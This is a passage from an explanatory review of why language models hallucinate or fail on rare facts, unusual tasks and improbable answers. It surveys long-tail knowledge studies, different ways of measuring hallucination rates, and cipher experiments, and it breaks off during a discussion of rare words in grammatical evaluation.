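# Hallucination and robustness failures of language models on rare and low-probability inputs, with the case of medical dialogue

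## What counts as a low-probability context, and what counts as a hallucination?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers build it by fitting a neural network to a very large body of writing, most of it from the Internet. People now use such models to answer questions, write software and discuss symptoms, but the models sometimes produce fluent, confident falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong, when the company's researchers asked it for the title of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

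Few documents mention that dissertation, and language models may make more errors where their training text was thin or irregular. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that because these models are shaped by predicting the next word in Internet text, their accuracy should drop when the task, the right answer or the input is improbable. This should happen even in tasks such as counting letters, where probability ought to be irrelevant. Researchers use both "low probability" and "hallucination" in several ways, so both terms need careful definition when testing this idea and asking how much it explains about errors in medical conversations.

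### Next-word prediction

Given the beginning of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could follow. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference rarely matters here.) The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these word probabilities, each conditional on the words before it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write it like this, with a hat on the p to mark the model's estimate:

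p̂(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p̂(w₁) × p̂(w₂ | w₁) × … × p̂(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

In an invented example, a model gives "The" a probability of 0.06 as an opening word, "patient" 0.002 after "The", "has" 0.1 after "The patient", and "asthma" 0.01 after "The patient has". The probability of the sentence is the product of these figures, 0.00000012, or about one in eight million. If the last word is "scurvy" instead, with a probability of 0.00005, the sentence becomes 200 times less likely. Longer sentences also get smaller products because they contain more factors, so researchers compare texts of different lengths using perplexity, the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the word probabilities. A higher perplexity means less predictable text, and it is about 54 for the asthma sentence and 202 for the scurvy one.

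A language model's probabilities do not measure whether statements are true. The training text does not label statements as true or false, and a popular misconception can easily be more probable than its correction.

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first and longest, pretraining, they adjust it to give high probability to the training text, which produces a base model. A base model continues text, like autocomplete, so after an exam question it may supply an answer or another question. Later training turns it into an assistant, typically through examples of good responses and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Most people use models that have gone through both stages. McCoy and colleagues based their predictions on pretraining alone, conjecturing that it does more to form a model's basic character, and left the effects of later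 training for future work. That is a reasonable place to start, but a claim about base models may not hold for assistants.

### Three senses of low probability

In the most familiar sense, a context is low-probability because the fact or name it concerns is rare in the training text. An everyday example is a question about the birthplace of Doğan Güzel, a Turkish cartoonist. *TailNLG* (2026), a benchmark on little-documented subjects, contrasts him with London and Google. A medical example is a question about the starting dose of a drug for a metabolic disease that only a handful of case reports describe. A fact can be rare even when it concerns a common name. A film star's name may appear in a million documents, only one of which mentions the star's primary school by name.

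A context can also be improbable as a string of words, whatever facts it involves. McCoy and colleagues divide this sense into three parts. Task probability is the chance that a randomly chosen piece of text illustrates the task. Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Internet users often hide spoilers with a shift of 13 (rot-13), while a shift of two (rot-2) is about 60 times rarer in Internet text and no harder in principle. Output probability is the probability of the correct answer. The number 30 appears in ordinary writing much more often than 29, so when the task is to count letters, the correct answer for a list of 29 is less probable than for a list of 30. Input probability is the probability of the text the user supplies. The researchers varied the last two by taking news sentences such as "Are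 they now building a bridge of their own?", swapping in grammatical but odd words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and then shuffling the result into nonsense.

Counting 29 letters is an everyday example of a task whose correct answer is an unlikely string. A medical example is calculating the dose for a child who weighs 19.4 kilograms and needs 1.5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram. The correct dose is 29.1 milligrams, which is an unlikely string because written doses tend to be round.

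In the remaining sense, a low-probability context is a case that breaks a common pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions the question of which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead. Most sentences that mention both treat lead as the heavy one, but here the two weigh the same. The medical counterpart is an atypical presentation, in which a disease's symptoms differ from the textbook picture, such as a heart attack that causes nausea and exhaustion but no chest pain. Much has been written about heart attacks, and every word in the patient's message may be ordinary. Only the combination is unusual, and a surface correlation (a link between features that is often right but does not determine the answer) points to a different diagnosis, perhaps a stomach complaint.

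These senses overlap in practice. *TailNLG* reports higher perplexity for little-documented entities than for well-documented ones, so rare names tend to produce unlikely strings. A case can still be improbable in one sense and not in another. The capital of France is very well documented, but its name in rot-2 is "Rctku", a very improbable string. An obscure clerk's birthplace may appear in only one document and still be London, a likely answer. Experiments with ciphers are therefore only indirect evidence about rare diseases, and a study of rare diseases may provide little evidence about common diseases with odd symptoms.

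A disease can be common in the world but rare in text. Scabies affects far more people than Ebola, but much less is written about it. A language model's accuracy should depend on the amount of text, and some direct evidence supports this. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English Wikipedia after marking which passages mentioned which people, places and things, including indirect mentions such as "the team". The number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a question was a better predictor of whether a model would answer correctly than the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which researchers had long used as a measure of popularity. Most studies don't have access to the training text, so they rely on proxies such as page views, database entries or, in medicine, the number of patients with a disease. A weak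 result in those studies may only mean that the proxy was poor.

### The long tail

People write down a few facts very often and a very large number only a few times each. These rarely written facts are called the long tail. The table below uses invented data and divides 300 mentions of 76 facts into thirds, starting with the most frequent fact.

| Part | Number of facts | Mentions of each | Total mentions |
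|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Torso | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Tail | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Tail | 40 | 1 | 40 |

The tail holds 70 of the 76 facts, or 92 per cent, but accounts for only a third of the mentions. Forty of its facts are singletons, which occur exactly once. There are also facts that the text never contains.

Real collections can be even more lopsided, though the degree depends partly on how popularity is measured. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same division into thirds to the film database IMDb, measuring popularity by users' votes. The head contained 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail 7,536,482, or 99.94 per cent of the total. For DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, it measured popularity by how much the database recorded about each entity, and the tail made up about 83 per cent of entities.

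The cut-off varies too. *TailNLG* counts an entity as long-tail if it falls outside the best-documented fifth, which accounts for some 80 per cent of the entries in Wikidata, another public database. Gottesman and colleagues classed a fact as a tail fact if its subject and answer appeared together in 100 passages or fewer. In their review of the field, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) found no agreed definition. They treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient, and sort the tail by language, culture, specialist domain and time. Two papers on "long-tail" questions may therefore have tested quite different things, so their percentages can't be compared without checking the cut-offs.

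### Hallucination and its neighbours

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) also includes fluent content that external evidence does not support. Together, these definitions make a hallucination a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by anything the model learned or was given. A misspelling is an error but not a hallucination, because it is not a plausible statement. Content invented on request, as in a short story, does not count either.

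A sentence can be a hallucination under one half of the definition but not the other. A claim about the world can be checked for truth, and a summary of a supplied document can also be checked for faithfulness to that document. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a summary stating that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, when the source article reported that the regulator approved it. That summary is both false and unfaithful. Alansari and Luqman describe a milder case, in which an answer correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The supplied reference does not contain that date, so the addition is unsupported, though it may well be true. Conversely, a faithful summary of a mistaken referral letter repeats the mistake, and a clinician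 who checks the summary only against the letter will not find it.

Many papers use the labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for such distinctions, but not consistently. Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or reality, while Alansari and Luqman call it extrinsic if it adds something that the source does not confirm. It is safer to state whether each claim is false, unsupported by a document, or both.

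Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Under its rules, a wrong name followed by "I am not totally sure" counts as incorrect rather than not attempted, because the response still contradicts the right answer.

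A model is robust if its answers stay equally good when the input changes in ways that should not matter. For example, a patient asking about ibuprofen should get equally good advice if they misspell the drug's name or use a brand name. A robustness failure need not involve hallucination. A model that answers correctly when the name is spelled correctly, but declines to answer when it is misspelled, is not robust even though it has said nothing false.

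A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often they are true. For example, of the answers to which a perfectly calibrated model gives 75 per cent confidence, three quarters are right. Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. When they asked models to state their confidence, the models consistently overstated it. When they asked a model each question 100 times and used the frequency of its most common answer as its confidence, one model, OpenAI's o1-preview, was roughly calibrated. Whether a model appears calibrated can therefore depend on how the researcher measures confidence. Calibration can also depend on the stage of training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning was less so.

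Calibration also differs from accuracy. A calibrated model that answers questions when it is 60 per cent sure will get four in ten of them wrong. Its confidence is useful only if it is used to decide something, such as when to abstain.

### One set of answers, three hallucination rates

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 50 correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 20 per cent of all questions, 29 per cent of the 70 questions it attempted, or 40 per cent of the 50 it either answered wrongly or declined. The table compares these figures with the same calculation for two real models, using OpenAI's published SimpleQA results.

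| Wrong answers divided by | Invented model (50 right, 20 wrong, 30 declined) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong, 52% declined) | o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong, 1% declined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20% | 26% | 75% |
| Attempted questions | 29% | 54% | 76% |
| Non-correct responses | 40% | 33% | 99% |

All three versions are in use. Sun and colleagues divide by all questions and count partly wrong answers as hallucinations. Wei and colleagues report the share of attempted questions that a model answers correctly, and subtracting that share from one gives the hallucination rate among attempts. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a database of facts, also subtracts abstentions from the total for one of its measures. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides by all responses that are not fully correct. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) does the same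 in a medical setting, and identifies refusals by searching for stock phrases.

The share of all questions that get a false answer is the chance that a user will receive a falsehood, but a model can bring it to zero by declining every question. The share of attempted answers that are false indicates how far to trust an answer when the model gives one. The share of non-correct responses that are false shows how often a model gives a false answer instead of declining when it cannot produce the right one, but even a model with 99 right answers and one wrong one has a rate of 100 per cent.

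The choice of measure can greatly change how two models compare. On the 6,000 questions that Jackson and colleagues used, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 39 per cent accuracy and an 81 per cent hallucination rate, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16 per cent accuracy and a 26 per cent hallucination rate. Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it declined to answer more often. If one excludes partly correct answers and recalculates, a little over half of the answers that each model gave were wrong.

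The hallucination rate also depends on whether one counts answers or claims, since one long answer may contain a dozen claims. In *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, models whose answers averaged 22 to 25 words tended to have more partial hallucinations than models whose answers averaged five to eight words, even when the models with longer answers were seldom completely wrong.

Any comparison of common and rare facts has the same problem. If a model declines to answer more often when a fact is rare, its wrong answers can be a smaller share of all questions but a larger share of the answers it gives.

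## Do models get rare facts wrong more often?

When language models answer from memory, they get rare facts wrong more often than common ones. Two research groups showed this in late 2022, and later work has mostly confirmed it. The early studies treated a wrong answer about a rare fact as a sign that the model had never learned it, but tests on newer models suggest that they store many rare facts and often fail to produce them when asked.

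### Counting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) estimated how much training text was relevant to each question in two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of training text. They then counted the documents that contained both the main entity in the question and the answer. For example, if the question asks which city the poet Dante was born in, a document that mentions both Dante and Florence is much more likely to say that he was born there than a document that mentions only one of them.

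These counts are crude. The researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions and found that 33 per cent contained enough to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. A count of ten may therefore include only three documents that give the answer. But simpler counts did worse. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy did not correlate with the number of documents mentioning the question's entity or with the number mentioning the answer.

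The main results come from models whose training text is public. The largest, BLOOM-176B, has 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 25 per cent on questions with ten relevant training documents to more than 55 per cent on those with 10,000. Smaller BLOOM models and the GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then picked 100 questions from each range of relevant-document counts, deleted every relevant document for those questions, and trained a new model on the remaining data. The new model did much worse than the original on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but the two differed little on questions that had only a few, because the original had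 already done badly on those.

This is good evidence that models learn such answers from the documents Kandpal and colleagues counted. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because the deletions cut each fact's count to roughly zero rather than, for example, from 10,000 documents to ten. The deletions also removed about 30 per cent of C4, so the new model had less training overall, which may explain a little of the drop.

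Larger models did better, but the gains were slow. On questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending this trend, the researchers estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, although the paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. Even the lower figure is thousands of times the size of BLOOM-176B.

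### Popularity as a stand-in

When a developer keeps its training text private, outsiders can't count the documents in it. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) instead used the monthly views of the Wikipedia page about the question's subject, which anyone can look up. Existing question sets mostly concerned famous subjects, so they built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, many about obscure subjects. They drew facts at random from Wikidata, covering 16 kinds of relation such as a person's occupation or a film's director, and used a template to turn each fact into a question.

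They tested ten models. The largest, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered 35 per cent of all the questions correctly but only 19 per cent of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. On those 4,000, GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15 and 16 per cent. Size therefore made little difference on the least popular subjects, and most of its benefit came from popular ones.

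Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models do better on rare facts, though the improvement is slow. The two groups probably disagree because they meant different things by "rare". Natural Questions is mostly about famous subjects, so even its rarest questions may concern better-documented facts than the rarest ones in PopQA.

The effect of popularity also depended on the kind of question. Accuracy on questions about film directors rose clearly with popularity, while accuracy on country questions was higher and showed no trend. A model can often guess someone's country from their name, and red is a reasonable guess for a colour. Some of the correct answers about rare subjects must therefore have been guesses, and the models may have learned even fewer of the rarest facts than their scores of 15 to 19 per cent suggest.

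Both groups measured accuracy, not hallucination. They marked an answer wrong if it did not match the reference, without separating false answers from refusals. Most of their prompts listed several questions, each followed by a short answer, so the models were unlikely to refuse.

### Is rarity the cause?

Questions about rare facts might be harder for other reasons, such as bad wording or ambiguous answers. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by looking at the accuracy of the people who had labelled Natural Questions, who could read the relevant Wikipedia text. Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. GPT-Neo models also did best on the rare questions when they were given the right Wikipedia passage with each question, so the rare questions were evidently no harder to understand.

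But finding an answer on a page is different from remembering it, and some rare facts, such as unusual names, may be harder to memorise regardless of how often they appear. The software that divides text into tokens usually keeps common English words whole, but Badhe and colleagues point out that it breaks rare names into many pieces. A model then has to learn a longer sequence to get the name right.

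Page views measure how many people read about a subject, not how much people have written about it. They are also counted per subject rather than per fact, so PopQA's measure would treat a question about a film star's primary school as popular because the star is. These flaws may explain why passage counts predicted accuracy better than page views did in experiments by Gottesman and colleagues. The correlation of about 0.4 that Mallen and colleagues found for GPT-3 may therefore understate the effect of training frequency.

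Kandpal and colleagues also tried to estimate document counts for GPT-3, whose training text is secret, by scaling up counts from a public collection. They put the results in an appendix because the estimates were uncertain. This substitution has some support, because document counts from the five collections they studied put TriviaQA questions in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. However, all five collections date from 2022 or earlier, and developers may since have filtered, repeated or rewritten their training text in ways that change how often a model sees a fact.

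### What repetition does to storage

Researchers can avoid these problems by inventing the facts, which lets them control how often each one appears. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people, gave them random attributes such as a birth date and an employer, and trained models with up to half a billion parameters on their biographies.

They measured storage in bits. Suppose there are 200 possible birth cities. A model that has learned nothing about a person gives the right city a probability of 1 in 200, while a model that has learned it perfectly gives it a probability of 1. The difference is log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. A model that gives the right city a probability of one half has stored 6.6 bits. For all of a person's attributes together, the total is

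log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

where the numbers are the possible pronouns, birth dates, birth cities, universities, degree subjects and employers.

The models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of their size, when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. At those rates, a model with 100 million parameters could store the facts about roughly four million of these people after 1,000 exposures each, but only two million after 100. The exact capacity is less certain, since *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

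Real training text also mixes facts of very different frequencies. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies from a pool of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared at most 0.2 times on average in the shorter runs. The models learned almost nothing about these people. They also stored about 20 times less about the people they saw 100 times than they did without the added biographies. Even after 1,000 exposures in this mixture, they stored about a quarter less than after 100 exposures without it. When the researchers instead filled the same space with repeated biographies of only 1,000 people, there was no loss. Rare facts may therefore interfere with one another much more than common facts interfere with them.

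Adding a special token to the start of each useful biography, as a web address might identify a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of two. A rare fact may therefore be easier to learn from a source recognisably full of facts than from a miscellaneous web page.

Varied wording in the training text matters too. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on one fixed biography for each of 100,000 people, then on questions and answers about half of those people. The models could reproduce the biographies but answered almost no questions about the other half correctly. Accuracy improved greatly when each person had several biographies with different wording or sentence order. It improved even for people with a single biography if others in the training text had several.

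This near-total failure is an extreme case, because internet text contains questions and answers as well as biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half of the people in the original training, the models correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the others, even when each person had only one biography. Still, a fact that appears in few documents will usually appear in few wordings, and a model may be able to complete the original sentence but not answer a question about the fact.

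### Stored but not recalled

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could either complete the sentence or answer a question when given the passage leading up to the answer, typically about 100 words. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two followed the order of the original text and two reversed it. For example, one question asked where the band Oasis played their first gig, and a reversed question asked which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model passed only if it usually answered all four correctly.

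The strongest models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when they answered immediately. The researchers also compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of pages. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro, where "reasoning" means text that the model generates before its answer.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages | Gap (percentage points) |
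|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that the model had stored, and could recall without reasoning, about 60 per cent of the rare facts and 84 per cent of the popular ones. Storing rare facts as reliably as popular ones would raise the 60 per cent by only about 3 points, while recalling them as reliably would raise it by about 20.

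The storage test is much easier than the recall test, which makes failures of recall look more common. The comparison between rare and popular facts is fairer because both kinds were tested the same way, but their storage scores are so close to 100 per cent that they could differ only slightly. Wikipedia is also a poor source of very rare facts. Developers are likely to give it priority in training, and even its least-read pages may be better represented in the training data than a fact that appears once on an obscure website. A model that stores nearly everything in Wikipedia therefore may not store nearly all very rare facts.

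The results for smaller models are closer to those of 2022. The smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion parameters, failed to store 85 per cent of the facts, compared with 23 per cent for the largest, with 27 billion. The storage gap between rare and popular facts was also much larger in a small Gemma model than in the strongest models. So missing knowledge may have been a reasonable explanation for many of the errors in the early studies, even if it explains fewer of the errors that newer models make about facts from Wikipedia.

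Multiple-choice questions provide further evidence that models fail to recall some facts they have stored. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of stored facts when the question followed the order of the text and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. When Calderon and colleagues offered a list of possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than the others for any of the 13 models.

### Traces of the right answer

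Other researchers have looked for signs of the correct answer inside models that give a wrong one. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can translate the numbers in a middle layer into provisional scores for the next token. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, did this for 500 PopQA questions in each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They called the correct answer readable if its first token scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight wrong answers of the same kind.

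The right answer was readable in 23 to 43 per cent of failures, depending on the model and the method of translation. A control method trained on random labels flagged the answer as readable in 10 to 15 per cent of failures, so some of these readings are probably chance. The answer was readable with all three real methods in only 10 to 16 per cent of failures.

Ruscio and Thompson also raised the final score of the correct first token to the level typical of the model's successful answers. The token then scored highest in 83 to 92 per cent of failures, but only 31 to 38 per cent of the full answers were correct. The edit's success is weak evidence about whether the model had stored the answer, because the researchers had to supply it. The edit also tended to work slightly less well when the answer was readable.

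Better evidence comes from pairs of prompts that asked the same question in different formats, where a model answered only one correctly. The researchers copied the model's internal state, about three quarters of the way through the layers, from the successful prompt into the failing one. The model then chose the correct first token in 56 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with at most 12 per cent when the state came from a different question. These models had clearly stored the facts, but a search through 500 questions found only 18 to 45 such pairs per model.

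The same experiments tested whether models wrongly produce common words in place of rare ones. In 67 to 82 per cent of failures, the model's average internal state already favoured the wrong token over the right one, and this bias was related to how common the tokens were. But removing the part of the signal most closely associated with frequency corrected only 2 to 5 per cent of failures. A preference for common words seems to contribute to these errors, but it does not seem to be the main cause of most of them.

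*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examined the probabilities that nine assistant models gave to the first token of an answer. A correct answer can begin with any of several tokens, which may split its probability among them. In one example, the correct answer was St Basil's Cathedral, and the first tokens "Saint", "St" and "C" had a combined probability of about 0.5. The model instead chose "Mos", the beginning of "Moscow", because that token's probability of 0.31 was higher than that of any of the other three.

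The researchers called an error a commitment failure if the model assigned a combined probability of at least 0.2 to the possible openings of the correct answer. Commitment failures rose from 16 per cent of errors in the smallest models to 47 per cent in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

That does not mean the Llama model had stored the answers to nearly half of the questions it got wrong. In about 80 per cent of commitment failures, the models chose a correct first token and then continued incorrectly, for example by producing "Adam Levine" when the answer was "Adam Smith". The model may have given "Adam" a high probability because it was predicting the wrong Adam, as Yeom and colleagues acknowledge. The clearer cases, in which the model chose a first token that could not begin the correct answer, made up 170 of the Llama model's 1,659 errors, or about 10 per cent.

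Neither study compared rare facts with common ones. Together they suggest that some errors involve stored answers, but only Calderon and colleagues' work indicates that rare facts are especially prone to such errors.

### Why reasoning text helps

Reasoning can help models recall facts even when a question has no steps to work through, such as where a band first played. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on and off. They sampled 100 answers to each question and checked whether any was correct. Reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer in all three models, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on a corrected subset of SimpleQA. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, since a hundred attempts at a year will often include the right one, but reasoning also improved the models' results with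 a single attempt.

Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on a set of simpler template questions. On SimpleQA, performance improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

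Related facts also help the model answer correctly. Without reasoning, it gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. It was also right without reasoning when the researchers included the facts from that list in the question, leaving out the statement that gave the answer. Meaningless text of similar length did not help. Across both question sets, related facts worked better than meaningless text.

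However, the model may invent these related facts. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA, the final answer was correct 41.4 per cent of the time when all the checked facts were true and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On the template questions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. Hard questions might cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The difference was smaller but remained.

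This may limit how much reasoning helps with the rarest facts. Reasoning helped Gemini 3 Pro more with rare Wikipedia facts than with popular ones, but those rare facts came from pages with related information. A model that has stored little else about a subject has fewer true facts to draw on and may be more likely to invent false ones.

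## Do models do worse when the task or the right answer is unusual?

Language models have decoded simple ciphers much more accurately when the message was a likely sentence than when it was an unlikely one. They have also done much better with common ciphers than with rare ones that are just as simple. Answering a question about a rare fact requires having learned that fact, but anyone who knows the alphabet and the cipher's rule can decode any message, however strange. Models trained to reason make fewer of these errors, though controlled tests in 2024 and early 2025 still found signs of the same bias toward likely text.

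### Why likely text has an advantage

McCoy and colleagues predicted these errors using Bayes' rule. A model that receives an input should choose the output with the highest probability given that input, which is

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

The last term is the same for every candidate output, so only the first two matter. P(output), the prior, is how probable the output is as a piece of text, regardless of the input. P(input | output), the likelihood, measures how well the output accounts for the input. Only one output fits a message in a known cipher, so every other candidate should have a likelihood of zero, and the prior should make no difference. But a neural network's estimates are rarely perfect. If it gives a wrong answer a likelihood slightly above zero, a high prior can make that answer the most probable.

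In one test sentence, the researchers changed "others" to "otters", producing a sentence about the need to "collaborate with otters for sustainable impact". They encoded it in rot-13, where "otters" becomes "bggref" and "others" would be "bguref". The table uses invented probabilities to show how a model might compare the two words.

| Candidate | Prior in this sentence | Likelihood of "bggref" | Product |
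|---|---|---|---|
| otters (correct) | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 |
| others (wrong) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The correct word fits the cipher text 90 times better than the wrong word, "others", but "others" is 1,000 times more probable in the sentence. Overall, "others" is therefore favored by about 11 to 1, and it is the word GPT-4 wrote. The correct word would be favored only if the likelihood for "others" were below 0.0009.

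A rare task makes this worse, because a model trained on few examples of it estimates likelihoods less accurately. Suppose the same message were in an unfamiliar cipher, and the model gave "otters" a likelihood of 0.3 and "others" 0.1. The wrong word, "others", would now be favored by more than 300 to 1.

McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe the problem that a model has to solve. The model may solve it without calculating a prior and a likelihood separately. Their prediction also isn't limited to systems trained to predict the next word. In the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), they note that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences.

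They expected the probability of the input to matter less than that of the task or the answer. Neural networks can usually handle new inputs that resemble familiar ones, so a rare input should cause trouble mainly when the model needs to have learned something about that particular input.

### Testing the prediction

The 2023 study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, and the journal version added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. In most experiments the models had to answer without writing out any steps. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

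| What varied | Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Putting reversed sentences back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Answer | Forming a word from first letters | 76% | 67% |
| Task | Joining first letters or second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Task | Sorting words alphabetically or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Task | Decoding rot-3 or rot-2 | 76% | 2% |
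| Input | Encoding sentences in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Input | Giving a public figure's birthday | 99% | 23% |

In the first two tasks, the least probable answers were scrambled sentences, which people might also find harder. The "otters" sentences are a better test because they are grammatical and differ from ordinary ones by a single word. (Medical researchers have made comparable changes to the wording and answer options of exam questions.) Both GPT models produced the likelier word more often than the correct one. Substituting a likelier word is useful when the unlikely word is a typing error, but not when the user means it.

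The ciphers are also the best evidence that the frequency of a task matters. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of one, three and 13, the three most common in web text, but less than 3 per cent with any other shift. Difficulty can't explain why it handles shifts of one and three but fails at two. Accuracy didn't follow frequency exactly, since GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with 13, which is by far the most common. The researchers suggest that its training text may have contained a different mix of documents than the public collection in which they counted ciphers.

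Sorting in reverse might be harder for reasons other than rarity, so GPT-4 was also tested on sorting numbers. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted 82 per cent of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order, so going backwards was not a problem in itself. The acronym result is harder to interpret, because the second letter of a word may be harder to extract from a token than the first. However, GPT-4 spelled 99.9 per cent of single-token words correctly in a separate test, which is evidence against that explanation.

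Many of the wrong answers were fluent. The correct decoding of one message, written with a shift of 12 letters, was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." With a shift of 10, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Bayes' rule predicts these hallucinations for a model that has hardly learned a cipher. The model's likelihoods are nearly the same for different answers, so its output depends mostly on the prior, which is high for famous quotations.

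The journal version found similar patterns in the other models, with exceptions. Gemini 1.0 decoded no shift ciphers, so the test could not reveal any effect of probability. Claude 3 handled some rare shifts well, although it too did unusually well at 13. McCoy and colleagues argue only that improbable cases are harder for language models, not that they are impossible. If a model eventually gets everything right, that would not contradict their claim, but the claim would matter less in practice.

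### Rare words in the input

In most of the tasks, the probability of the input had little or no effect. The main exception is birthdays, which fits the prediction. No rule leads from a name to a date, so the model must have learned that person's birthday, and models are known to have difficulty with rare facts.

Research on grammar also suggests that rare words need not cause errors. In *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*, White and Arase (2026) modified BLiMP, a standard collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. They replaced words in both sentences of each pair to make a new collection, FreqBLiMP. For example, "Irene hired that man" and "Irene hired those man" might become "Irene revitalized that procurator" and "Irene revitalized those procurator". They then checked whether four open models, with 1 to 8 billion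 parameters, gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

The replacement words came from three frequency ranges. Words in the most common range occur roughly 4,000 to 100,000 times per billion words of text, and those in the rarest range roughly 16 to 100 times.

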